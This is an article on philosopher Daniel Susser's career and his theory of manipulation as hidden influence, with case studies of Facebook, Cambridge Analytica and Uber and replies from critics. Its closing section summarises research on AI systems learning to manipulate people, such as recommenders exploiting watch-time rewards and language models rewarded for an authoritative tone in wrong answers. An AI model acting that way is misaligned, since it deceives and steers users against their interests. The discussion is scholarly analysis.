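# Daniel Susser: career and work on privacy, manipulation and autonomy

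## From Stony Brook to Cornell: posts, collaborators and early work on privacy

Daniel Susser is a philosopher of technology and an associate professor of information science at Cornell University. He writes about privacy, how digital systems influence people, and the decisions computers make about them. His best-known work is a pair of 2019 papers written with the philosophers Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. The papers define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decisions, and argue that its main harm is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can recognise and endorse. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Daniel Susser*, one of his aims is to clear up conceptual problems that stand in the way of law and policy. His papers fit that aim well, since he repeatedly takes a word that critics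 of technology already use, such as "privacy" or "exploitation", and asks what it means.

### Career

Susser earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and philosophy at George Washington University, where he wrote an honours thesis in 2007 on intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things. He then went to Stony Brook University in New York State for a doctorate in philosophy. The university's *Placement* list dates his PhD to 2015 and gives Eduardo Mendieta as his adviser and "Hermeneutic Privacy: On Identity, Agency, and Information" as his dissertation title. ("Hermeneutic" means having to do with interpretation.) The library's record of the dissertation, Susser (2015), lists four other people with Mendieta under "Advisor", including Don Ihde, whose philosophy of technology Susser draws on throughout his early papers.

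Susser held a postdoctoral research fellowship at the Information Law Institute at New York University's School of Law. He also belonged to the institute's Privacy Research Group and was a visiting scholar in NYU's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, according to Penn State's *Susser awarded Haile Family Early Career Professorship at IST*. By August 2015 he was an assistant professor of philosophy at San José State University, in Silicon Valley, where Magnuson's *Profile* introduced him as the department's newest member. He said in the profile that he loved technology, and then said, "My goal is to worry about it rigorously and constructively."

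In 2018 he left a philosophy department for Penn State, where his main post was an assistant professorship in the College of Information Sciences and Technology. He was also a research associate in the university's Rock Ethics Institute and had an affiliation with philosophy. The college later gave him its three-year Haile Family Early Career Professorship. He also worked again with his old adviser, Mendieta; the Rock Ethics Institute's *Technology* page lists them as joint conveners of an initiative on ethics in engineering education.

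He joined Cornell in fall 2023. India Education Diary's *11 new faculty to join Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of CIS*, a reprint of the college's announcement, lists him as one of three new arrivals that semester. He also helps run a working group on AI and human values for people from Cornell, Syracuse and Rochester. The CNY Humanities Corridor's *DH11* page lists his fellow organisers as Jens Kipper and Jonathan Herington of Rochester and Johannes Himmelreich of Syracuse. The group's topics for 2026–27 include the effect of AI on human relationships and whether language models can be said to think.

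### Roessler and Nissenbaum

Beate Roessler is professor emerita at the University of Amsterdam, where she led the philosophy department's group on Philosophy and Public Affairs until she retired in 2025. She is best known in this field for *The Value of Privacy*, published in German in 2001 and in English in 2005. In it she argues that nobody can lead an autonomous life without privacy. To be autonomous, on her account, is to be able to ask how one wants to live and what sort of person one is trying to be. Van der Sloot (2016), who sorts theories of privacy by the value that privacy serves in each, places hers under individual autonomy. This slightly understates her thesis, since many things serve autonomy without being necessary for it.

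Helen Nissenbaum is known for the theory of contextual integrity, which she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). According to the theory, each social setting, such as a clinic, school or workplace, has norms about what information may pass to whom, and a flow of information respects privacy only if it follows those norms. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by passing the same facts to the patient's employer, even though the patient had already disclosed them. Looking back on the 2010s in *From Procedural Rights to Political Economy*, Susser credits the theory with giving precision and moral force to the intuition that privacy is social and depends on context.

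Roessler was a visiting professor at New York University from January to June 2017. By June 2018 the three had written a joint paper, "Online Manipulation". It won a best-paper award at that year's Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Washington, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Prof. dr. B. (Beate) Roessler* page.

### Bodies and tools

Before he wrote about privacy, Susser wrote about machines and minds as a doctoral student. *Artificial Intelligence and the Body* (Susser 2013) discusses the critique of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI researchers Dreyfus criticized assumed that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols by formal rules, and that everything knowable about the world breaks down into separate facts. Dreyfus replied that meaning depends on context and that no rules can determine what the context is.

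Susser explains the point with an example from Wittgenstein. A walker on a country road meets a signpost with an arrow. To read it, she has to know that the marks matter and that the sturdiness of the post does not. She knows this because she sees it as a sign. She can see it that way because she is on a journey, and the idea of a journey makes sense only against a still larger background. A program that tried to work this out by rule would need another rule at every step to determine which background applied. People avoid this regress because they are in the situation from the start, with bodies that limit what they can perceive, determine what they can reach and do, and keep nudging them towards a better hold on whatever they are dealing with.

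That is an account of human beings, and Susser wanted to know what it implies for everything else. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent, and their bodies are nothing like ours. If intelligence needs a body, what would count as a body in an artificial creature? He found an answer in the work of Mark Bickhard, who studies physical systems that last only while something keeps them out of equilibrium with their surroundings. A candle flame helps to keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but it can't switch to another method when conditions change. A bacterium can switch between swimming, when it is heading towards more sugar, and tumbling, when it is heading towards less. Bickhard calls this ability to switch between ways of keeping oneself going "recursive self-maintenance", and Susser proposes that a physical system with that ability is a body. He argues that researchers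 should stop attaching humanoid bodies to complex computers and build small, simple systems that have to be intelligent to continue existing.

This argument has not held up well as a forecast about AI. Susser wrote that Dreyfus had shown "conclusively" that the body is fundamental to all intelligent life, but language models, which have no such body and no life to sustain, now do much that the argument suggested would be impossible. One can still argue that they lack a stake in how things turn out, which even a bacterium has, but that is a claim about what they are and doesn't obviously limit what they can do. The premise about context has held up better, and Susser's work on privacy depends on it.

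He also drew on Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, a school that studies how particular tools shape people's experience of the world. Ihde's simplest example is a pair of glasses, which become "transparent" when the wearer sees through them and stops noticing them. (In debates about regulation, "transparency" usually means disclosure, but here it means that something goes unnoticed.) In his 2017 chapter *Transparent Media and the Development of Digital Habits*, Susser asks how such tools affect habits. People learn habits from feedback. Someone burned by a hot stove, for example, learns to keep their distance. But a tool that works smoothly gives feedback about the task and almost none about itself. This does no harm with a hammer, since not much happens inside one, but it can with a computer. Someone opens an attachment that seems to come from a colleague, and it installs a program that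 records every keystroke, including bank passwords. The screen looks the same as before, so the person gets no feedback that would teach them to be more careful next time.

Susser's remedy is "strategic opacity", which means designing devices to interrupt people at well-chosen moments. He had seen this on a website where philosophers looking for jobs repeatedly checked whether posts had been filled. After enough visits, a message suggested that they do something more productive. He concedes that people stop noticing text warnings, and that most now click "I accept" without reading. He therefore turns to the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who recommends notices that people see or hear as part of the experience, such as a sound or a display of the data a site is about to send. Susser offers no evidence that people would not get used to these too. The chapter's diagnosis is more durable than its remedy,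 and it matters for his later work on manipulation because it is easy to hide an influence in a device that its user has stopped noticing.

Ihde was mainly interested in instruments that show scientists the natural world. Susser (2016), in *Ihde's Missing Sciences*, extends the analysis to big data, which he treats as an instrument for looking at ourselves. One of his two cases is a study of digitised books that counted how often each year's number appears in print. Mentions of "1880" took until 1912 to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" had done so by 1983, and the researchers concluded that society is forgetting its past faster. In the other case, researchers from Facebook and Cornell worked with 1.3 million Facebook users and tried to identify each person's romantic partner from the pattern of friendships alone. How little two people's mutual friends knew one another was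 a better guide than how many mutual friends they had, since couples tend to share friends from separate parts of their lives.

Susser doesn't dispute either result, but he notes that both studies record behaviour and leave out the reasons for it. They can show that two things go together, but they don't cover what the author of a book had in mind or why two people became friends. Susser acknowledges that every instrument leaves something out. The method in these studies leaves out what people could best explain about themselves, and in the same year he treated that omission as a privacy problem.

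### Privacy as self-authorship

Most theorists define information privacy, the kind that concerns what others know about a person, as control over personal information. In his dissertation, Susser argued that this idea is incoherent, because nothing distinguishes personal information from other information, and impracticable, because information of any sort is nearly impossible to control. He proposed "norms of hermeneutic privacy" to protect people's part in how others interpret them.

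The published article is more generous to the other side. Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, begins with the definitions he means to reject. In 1967 Alan Westin described privacy as a claim to determine for oneself when, how and to what extent others receive information about one. A year later Charles Fried called it "the control we have over information about ourselves". Susser thinks these writers are right about why people care: they want a say in how others know them. He thinks they are wrong about how people exercise that say. The control view treats information as if it were already knowledge, so that to withhold a fact is to withhold understanding and to release it is to hand understanding over. Facts have to be interpreted first, and the same fact can support quite different stories. (This is the signpost again, with a person in place of the arrow.)

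His example is a student who falls asleep in every class. The instructor decides that she is immature and goes to too many parties. In fact, she works nights, looks after her young son in the mornings while her husband is at work, and sleeps for a few hours in the afternoon before class. Once she explains this, the instructor may offer help in office hours or another time for the exam. He had misjudged her even though the fact he started with was accurate. Her explanation put that fact in a different context, which changed the choices open to her.

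From cases like this, Susser defines information privacy as drawing "epistemic boundaries" between what other people ought to know about a person and what they ought not to. People draw these boundaries by concealing things, but also by revealing them, choosing when and to whom, and correcting misunderstandings afterwards. A pregnant woman may time her announcement with care, and a teacher can say nothing to students about his sex life without being dishonest. Susser calls the whole activity "social self-authorship", which means having a real part in deciding who one is in the eyes of others. Sociologists call much the same thing "impression management", but he finds that term misleading because it implies that people are in charge of their reputations, and nobody is. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated the information that people give from the information they "give off", as a candidate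 does whose hand shakes in an interview. There has always been too much of the second kind to control, and people gossiped long before computers. In Susser's view, it helps people most when those who judge them stay willing to revise the judgement.

Susser argues that information technology threatens self-authorship by making it both "invisible and unnecessary". He describes how the travel site Orbitz offered costlier hotels to people who visited it on Apple computers, reasoning that someone who buys an expensive computer will want an expensive room. Those customers had no idea that they had told Orbitz anything. In a classroom people can look round and see who is watching, but online they often don't know that they have an audience, so they can't correct the impression they give. Orbitz also had no need to ask customers what they wanted. Guessing from behaviour costs less than inviting people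 to give their own account, so organisations that hold enough data come to rely on the guess.

He also thinks this problem is easier to solve than the loss of control. Spam filters and weather apps need data to work, so people will keep losing control unless they give such things up, but designers could build systems that show users how they are being interpreted and let them contribute. This is too hopeful, given his own views. If companies guess because guessing is cheap, it will still be cheap with a better interface, and something else would have to make them listen to users.

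A defender of the control view has a good answer to the example of the sleeping student. The student corrects the instructor's impression by telling him more about her job, her son and her hours. She decides whether to share this, when, and with whom, which are all decisions that Westin's definition covers. On this reply, shaping an interpretation is mostly a matter of releasing further information, and Susser has described control under another name. Some control theorists also go beyond the question of who has which facts. Warner (2014), in *Self, Privacy, and Power*, includes a say over how others may use one's information, and argues that people need this control to become many-sided selves through their various social roles. That is close to Susser's own picture of social life, although Warner is a control theorist. Warner could object to Orbitz without any new theory, because the customers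 never agreed to that use of their data.

The defender can go further and argue that being misread is not a loss of privacy. If the instructor had kept thinking the student was lazy, he would have been unfair to her, but he wouldn't have learned anything he shouldn't know. Contextual integrity supports this argument, since an instructor who notices who is asleep in class breaks no classroom norm. And to be understood, the student had to reveal facts about her family that she might have preferred to keep private.

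Susser can accept much of this, because he counts control as one of the means of self-authorship. But he can still maintain that being able to refuse is different from being heard. Even in Warner's generous version, control only lets a person refuse to have data collected or used for a particular purpose. It doesn't oblige someone who already holds the data, lawfully and with consent, to listen when the person says that the holder has drawn the wrong conclusion. Whether that duty belongs to privacy or fairness is partly a question about words. The duty is central to the student's case, though, since her explanation helped only because the instructor was prepared to change his mind.

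## Manipulation as hidden influence: the account written with Roessler and Nissenbaum

Susser's early papers describe customers who didn't know that a travel site was assessing them, and devices that their users had stopped noticing. With Roessler and Nissenbaum, he moved from what such systems infer about people to what they get people to do. *Online Manipulation* (2019) gives their full argument, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) gives a shorter version for policymakers. By then many people were accusing technology companies of manipulation, but the three thought few had said clearly what it was.

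People also speak of manipulating the press or an election. Susser and colleagues set this sense aside because they think the underlying worry is that someone is steering the individuals who read the news and vote.

### Persuasion and coercion

Influencing a decision means changing either the options or how the person understands them. In the long paper's example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work later. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts would bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay, which the philosopher Joel Rudinow would call a "resistible incentive". Susser and colleagues count both approaches as persuasion, since both are open and the staff can still refuse.

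If the manager threatens to fire anyone who leaves early, or pulls out a gun, she is coercing her employees. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. What counts as acceptable depends partly on the person, since a salesman with another job lined up can ignore a threat of dismissal.

Coercion takes away choice but must leave its victims able to reason, because a threat only works on someone who understands it. Coerced people can explain afterwards exactly why they acted, and a few refuse, as some Germans did when the Nazis threatened them with death for protecting Jewish neighbours. Manipulation interferes with how people make decisions, so they act without fully understanding why. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum write that a manipulated person feels "played", while a coerced person feels used.

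Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum conclude that manipulation is hidden influence. In the shorter paper, they call an influence hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

### The martini cases

The main rival theory they consider is Robert Noggle's, which treats beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at what a person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. On this view, manipulating someone means moving a lever away from its ideal setting.

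Susser and colleagues answer with two stories about a person who loves martinis and ought not to drink. In one, friends who don't want to drink alone parade the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. They have made her want something she has no good reason to want, so on Noggle's theory they have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues disagree, because she knew what her friends were doing and made the decision herself. She could weigh their influence, resist it or surrender to it. If she truly couldn't resist, her friends coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason.

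In the other story she plans an evening of drinking, which she agrees is a bad idea. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads them and decides not to drink. This is a better decision, as she would agree, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that her friends manipulated her. If she found out why the articles had appeared, she would realise that she had been acting on someone else's plan.

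Together the stories are counterexamples to Noggle's account, since one describes an influence for the worse that isn't manipulation and the other an influence for the better that is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that the important difference is that the friends with the martinis acted openly. But the articles in the other story were also in plain view, and they need not have been false. The friends in that story hid only their purpose. If hiding a purpose is enough to make an influence manipulative, the definition is wide and covers a good deal of ordinary tact.

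Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also deny that blatant guilt trips are manipulation, because the influence is not hidden. Their view is more contestable in the case of an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to relapse in order to beat him to a promotion. Several philosophers call both cases manipulation, and the main dispute about the account is whether influence this open can be manipulative.

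### Deception and nudges

Deception is one way to hide an influence. If the manager has no authority to fire anyone, or her gun is a convincing fake, her staff know that she is influencing them but have a false belief about how. Susser and colleagues therefore treat deception as a kind of manipulation. A manipulator can also use true statements, by framing accurate information misleadingly, stressing an unimportant fact so that it gets too much weight, or mentioning what the target's friends believe. During a quarrel, a passing reference to last week may be enough to manipulate a partner who still feels guilty about it.

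Nudges are harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "choice architecture" to mean the setting in which people make a decision, including which options appear and how. A nudge is a change to that setting that predictably steers behaviour without forbidding options or changing incentives much. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, where people are more likely to take it.

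Susser and colleagues think a nudge is manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By this standard, most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not manipulative, because they are open and correct such weaknesses. Nutrition labels are a clear example. Minnesota's message to taxpayers that 90 per cent of residents pay their taxes is a less clear case, because it was true but its purpose may have been hidden. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria example "plausibly manipulative", but add that its benefits might justify it.

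Sunstein had objected to defining manipulation by hiddenness, because it is hard to say what has to be out in the open. Susser and colleagues reply that a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets doesn't also have to explain the psychology that makes them work. Nobody understands everything that affects a decision, so people rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker correctly assumes that health officials want to put people off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the assumption would be false and the influence hidden. This is a good answer. It also makes the test depend on what ordinary people understand, which changes as they learn how a technology works.

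They also find a problem in Sunstein's definition, under which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity for reflection. Sunstein thinks it may be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save a victim. But if the trick is justified, it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should, so it isn't manipulation. If the test is hiddenness instead, one can say that the trick is manipulation and does some harm, but that the harm is worth it.

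### Why they judge practices

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add that the influence must be hidden intentionally. People know that moods and surroundings affect their choices in ways they don't notice, but they don't expect, and shouldn't have to expect, that somebody has arranged those surroundings to influence them.

Manipulation is still hard to prove, because it happens only if the attempt affects the target's decision-making. In this it resembles deception, which requires that the victim believe what was said, while a lie can be shown from the liar's words alone. Outsiders usually cannot establish such an effect when a company is secretive and has millions of users.

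Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore judge manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they succeed in a given case. Such practices are marked by being hidden, exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and being targeted, though strictly only hiddenness is necessary. Exploiting a weakness is usually how a hidden influence works, and targeting makes it more effective, so a closely targeted practice is more worrying than one that treats everyone alike. The shorter paper's definition is less careful because it includes targeting and exploitation.

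### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked Facebook strategy document, the company could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could target those moments. Susser and colleagues find all three marks here. The targeting is individual, it is designed to exploit a weakness, and few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. They call the practice manipulative "beyond any doubt" and leave open only whether Facebook engaged in it.

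Facebook responded in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state and had never used the research to target advertisements. More evidence against that denial has since emerged. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that emotional targeting was widespread during her years as a policy executive at the company, and that the company sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted staff messages about how to respond to the newspaper. When the head of public policy asked if they really couldn't confirm that the company didn't target people by insecurity or mood, the deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

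The messages make the company's flat public denial look misleading, as Grassley says, but its inability to rule the practice out is not an admission. Wynn-Williams gives direct testimony, though she worked on policy, not on the advertising system. She cites a marketing guide to customers' emotions and a patent application on inferring personality, but neither document records an advertisement aimed at an unhappy teenager. The accusation is more credible than it was in 2019 but still unproven.

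Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained its data through a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but the app also collected data on their friends, which brought the total to perhaps 87 million accounts. The firm's chief executive boasted that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. One of its founders, by then a whistleblower, said it had built models to target people's "inner demons". Susser and colleagues judge this targeting manipulative for the same reasons as the Facebook case. In this case they have no doubt that the firm did it, but they call the size of the effect a mystery.

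Official findings support the outline of the story. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, found that the firm deceptively harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users to profile and target voters. In its earlier complaint, the FTC had alleged that the firm matched personality scores to voter records and used them for targeted advertising. The firm's boasts look weaker, because according to Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation*, the UK's Information Commissioner concluded that it had built its models mostly from off-the-shelf tools, and found signs that its staff were worried about their leaders' statements.

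By judging practices, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hoped to avoid settling whether the advertising worked, but they only partly succeed. They define a manipulative practice as one that a reasonable person should *expect* to result in manipulation, and it would be unreasonable to expect that of a technique that hardly ever works. Evidence about effectiveness therefore matters to whether the technique counts as manipulative, even though it can't settle whether the firm manipulated a particular voter.

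Uber is the most useful of the three cases because the verdicts differ. The company treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it can't order them to work and instead uses the app to influence where and how long they drive. Drivers earn more when demand is high and prices "surge". The app's heat maps appear to show where that is happening, but they mix current demand with predicted demand. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum find this clearly manipulative. *Invisible Influence*, Susser's own paper from the same year, quotes research by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat that explains how the maps came about. Uber used to show the exact surge premium alongside the colours. In October 2015 it removed the figures and kept the colours, so drivers went on following the maps without being able to see what they would earn.

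Two other Uber practices don't count as manipulation on this account, because drivers can see what is going on. The app queues the next ride before the current one ends, which gives drivers little time to decide whether to stop. It also sends messages to drivers who try to log off, for example that they are $10 away from making $330. These messages exploit people's fixation on goals, even meaningless ones. Susser and colleagues conclude that drivers may feel pressured by these practices without feeling tricked. The messages also aren't very targeted, but they would count as manipulation if Uber secretly timed them to the days when a driver's bills fell due.

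A practice can pass this test and still be unacceptable, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say there may be other objections to automatic queuing. They also mention, without judging it, that Uber staff adopted female personas in messages to a mostly male workforce because men were thought more likely to respond. This looks worse by their own three marks than either of the practices they clear.

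### What computers add

In 1978 Rudinow observed that people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves, so few would-be manipulators know another person well enough to exploit those weaknesses. Susser and colleagues argue that information technology has removed this limit. People now reveal their weaknesses all the time, not only by posting on social media but also by commuting, shopping and working, and sometimes just by having a friend who takes a quiz. Companies can also compare one person with millions of others and find tendencies the person has never noticed. The burden is unequal because the authorities watch some communities, including many communities of colour in America, more closely than others.

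Someone who knows a person's weakness still needs a way to act on it. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser returns to the cafeteria and imagines it rearranging itself for each person who walks in. This would be difficult with food, but websites and apps do it routinely. He calls them "adaptive choice architectures", meaning settings for decisions that machine learning adjusts to each user and keeps adjusting based on how the user responds. His example is Garmin's fitness app. When it detects that someone has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which is a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

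Susser's paper is about computers that influence the decisions people make for themselves. Most writing on the ethics of AI in 2019 dealt instead with decisions that computers make about people, such as who gets a loan. A fair and accurate system can still influence people covertly, so the usual remedies for biased algorithms don't address this problem.

The last advantage for a manipulator is that people stop noticing familiar devices, an idea Susser took from Ihde. Susser and colleagues are a little hasty in inferring that such technology is "already, in a real sense, hidden". An unnoticed screen isn't a hidden influence in their sense, because nobody has to have intended to conceal anything, though it does make concealment easier for someone who intends it.

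### The harm to autonomy

Calo, whose work on "digital market manipulation" came first, thinks the danger is that companies' interests diverge from their customers', so a company that knows a customer's weaknesses will use them to charge that customer as much as possible. Susser and colleagues agree that this happens, but they think it follows from a deeper harm to autonomy, because people who can't decide for themselves can't look after their interests either. A law that protects only consumers' money therefore doesn't address the underlying harm.

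Following a common division in philosophy, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum split autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competent people can think through their options, form intentions and act on them. Authentic choices rest on values and reasons that the chooser would endorse on reflection. People don't have to reflect on every step, as long as they could, if asked, give a rough account of their reasons and stand by it. The account also allows for outside influence, since people learn from others how to make independent decisions, and emotion and habit have a proper part in their decisions.

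Hidden influence damages both halves of autonomy, because a person can't deliberate well about a situation that somebody has secretly arranged, or endorse reasons that somebody has concealed. The shorter paper gives an example from advertising. A doctor's contact details on a health website are harmless, but Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they seem to feel worst. The patient might well benefit from the appointment, but wouldn't know why the thought of making one had come up just then.

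They accept that their account implies manipulation harms even people it helps. Someone who secretly gets a friend to eat better and exercise makes the friend healthier, but also "opaque to himself". They compare this to waking up one day without a bad habit one had fought for years, which would be welcome but baffling. They also quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator would do it better. The quotation supports them less than they suggest, because Scanlon objects to not choosing, and he would know if a decorator had taken over. The friend in their example does choose, but he can't see the arrangement his choice is based on.

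Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation interferes with how a person reaches a decision, even if the person would have made the same choice anyway. This is consistent with their view that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, provided that success means affecting the deliberation and not changing the result. However, it makes the harm very hard to observe from outside.

Social pressure raises a different difficulty for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Parents and teachers who tell girls that women are better suited to other careers also shape choices in ways that the girls may not see. The three reply that online manipulation targets particular individuals, using information about them, and that it is easy to find out who profits. But they have already said that targeting isn't strictly necessary for manipulation, so they have to rely mainly on the requirement of intention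 to distinguish it from social pressure.

On this account, manipulation always carries a harm, but it is not always wrong, because a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh that harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum judge political manipulation more severely than commercial manipulation because elections are supposed to register what citizens have decided for themselves, and covert influence on voters undermines that purpose. They add that Americans already tolerate more interference with shopping than with voting, citing the stricter rules on campaign advertising. The argument from democracy is stronger, because American law is not consistently stricter about politics. It forbids deceptive commercial advertising but protects much false political speech.

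### Remedies

Susser's own proposals are more demanding. In *Invisible Influence* he repeats his earlier call for devices that sometimes interrupt their users, and adds that companies should disclose what their adaptive systems are for and how they work. Because companies gain by acting against users and are hard to catch, he also wants them to have a strict duty of care, like a guardian's, to build systems that "beyond any doubt" advance users' interests. He concedes that this duty would not settle the case of a system that manipulates people for their own good.

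The shorter joint paper is deliberately moderate because Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum wanted to influence existing policy debates. They call for tighter limits on digital surveillance, since personal data lets manipulators find people's weaknesses. They also want policymakers to stop accepting personalisation as a sufficient reason to collect data. Zuckerberg had defended Facebook's practices by saying that people want relevant advertisements, but an advertisement can be relevant to someone's fears. Finally, they want regulators to consider context and tolerate less covert influence in politics than in shops.

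Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also want people to understand how they are being influenced, but doubt that privacy notices can achieve this. A target would need to know who the manipulator is, what strategy they are using and why. A notice short enough to read would leave most of that out, and a complete one would overwhelm the reader. This is the hardest of their proposals and the one closest to their theory. Limits on data would make manipulation less precise, but on their account a hidden influence can be manipulative without using any data. To counter the concealment itself, they call in general terms for better tools.

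## Where critics disagree, and how the account applies to AI systems

### Must manipulation be hidden?

The tools that Susser and colleagues call for would expose hidden influence, so they help only if manipulators need to hide. Several philosophers think manipulators often don't. In Anne Barnhill's example, a woman has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty, as he intends, and cancels. Robert Noggle cites Satan tempting Christ as he fasts in the wilderness. In Moti Gorin's case, two colleagues want the same promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, praises the pleasures of being drunk and makes no secret of why. During a stressful time she starts drinking again, her work suffers, and he gets the job.

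Susser and colleagues treat all three like the friends who parade martinis. The target knows what the other person is doing, so the influence is either coercion or persuasion by bad reasons. They disagree here with the philosopher Allen Wood, who ties manipulation to the subversion of rational choice. For them, manipulation depends on whether the target is aware of the influence, so an influence can be thoroughly irrational without being manipulative.

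This works tolerably well for the guilty daughter but badly for the alcoholic. Her rival isn't coercing her in their sense, because she still has the acceptable option of staying sober and he is attacking her ability to act on her own judgement. "Bad reasons" doesn't describe what he does well either, because he has picked the temptation she is least able to weigh.

Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds a case of his own. Zaire, an expert in online advertising, is nearly thirty and has no plans for children. She starts seeing advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why, tries to ignore them, and begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk's wartime case, taken from Krstić and Saville, is less convincing. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to Black American soldiers who defect. The soldiers know it's a trick, but their white comrades can't be sure that they know,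 and the resulting distrust leads the Americans to withdraw the Black units. Klenk says that this deceived nobody, but the scheme worked only because the white soldiers couldn't tell what the Black soldiers knew.

Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, a target who sees through an attempt hasn't been manipulated. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think of the car, and the buyer notices. Klenk finds it odd that the buyer's alertness, or luck, should determine whether the salesman manipulated him. He adds that the view could suggest that victims who could have noticed are to blame, and that it could encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies.

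But deception has the same structure, since a lie deceives only people who believe it, and I expect few readers would blame the victims of fraud.

In the long 2019 paper, Susser and colleagues also judge the salesman's practice by whether he tried to conceal what he was doing, so he isn't excused if a sharp buyer sees through it. Their policy position is close to Klenk's. They say that people can't resist hidden influence on their own, and that reform should start by holding the few companies that control the tools accountable.

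Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than hiddenness. Someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. Even if the salesman knows that the buyer has good reason to want the car, he acts manipulatively unless he chose his pitch because it would show the buyer those reasons. Klenk applies the same test to reminders from Headspace, a meditation app. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them simply to keep people using the app, whether or not they showed users a reason to be mindful.

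Each account counts some cases as manipulative that the other does not. Uber's message telling a driver they are $10 short of $330 is not manipulative on the 2019 account, because the influence is open. On Klenk's account it probably is, because the round number is no reason to keep driving and Uber wanted cars on the road. The friends who secretly posted articles about calories were manipulative on the 2019 account, but not on Klenk's if they chose the articles for the good reasons in them.

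Klenk's view handles the cases of Uber and the alcoholic better, but it is very broad. He admits that it covers a great deal of ordinary selling, and he is willing to count coercion as a kind of manipulation. He can accept this breadth because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong in itself. A regulator who adopted his definition would need a second theory to identify which cases are wrong.

Sunstein complained that it is hard to say what has to be in the open, and AI has made this problem more pressing. The 2019 reply was that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. But in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it is running. They also doubt that any single answer about which of these matters will fit every setting. So people often have no reliable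 assumption to use. In a 2018 Pew survey, more than half of Facebook users said they didn't understand why particular posts appeared in their feeds.

Part of this disagreement is factual, though no experiment can settle how to use the word "manipulation". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, but Zaire knows all about the influence and still wavers. Researchers can measure how much knowing about an influence helps people weigh it. If it helps a lot, hiddenness deserves its central place in the account, even if some manipulation happens in the open.

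### Must it be intended?

The 2019 account requires a manipulator who intends to hide the influence. This requirement is hard to apply to machine learning, because a system can learn to steer people without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues described several ways this could happen. If a video service rewards its recommender for watch time, the recommender may learn to push long series, because people hate to waste the hours they have already put in. Language models learn from text in which people manipulate each other, and further training on human approval can then reward them for whatever wins it, including an authoritative tone in a wrong answer.

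Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. More exactly, its actions must affect its reward through what people do or think. It may never act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Without a condition like this, a system that did something manipulative once, at random, would count as a manipulator. Intent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness, and they insist that designers stay responsible.

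Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could adopt this notion of intent, or they could look for the intention in the company. The second option seems easier, since they judge practices by what a reasonable person should expect, and a firm that trains a system to hold attention whatever the consequences should expect it to find people's weaknesses. But by their definition, if nobody intends to hide anything, the firm hasn't manipulated anyone, however foreseeable the result was.

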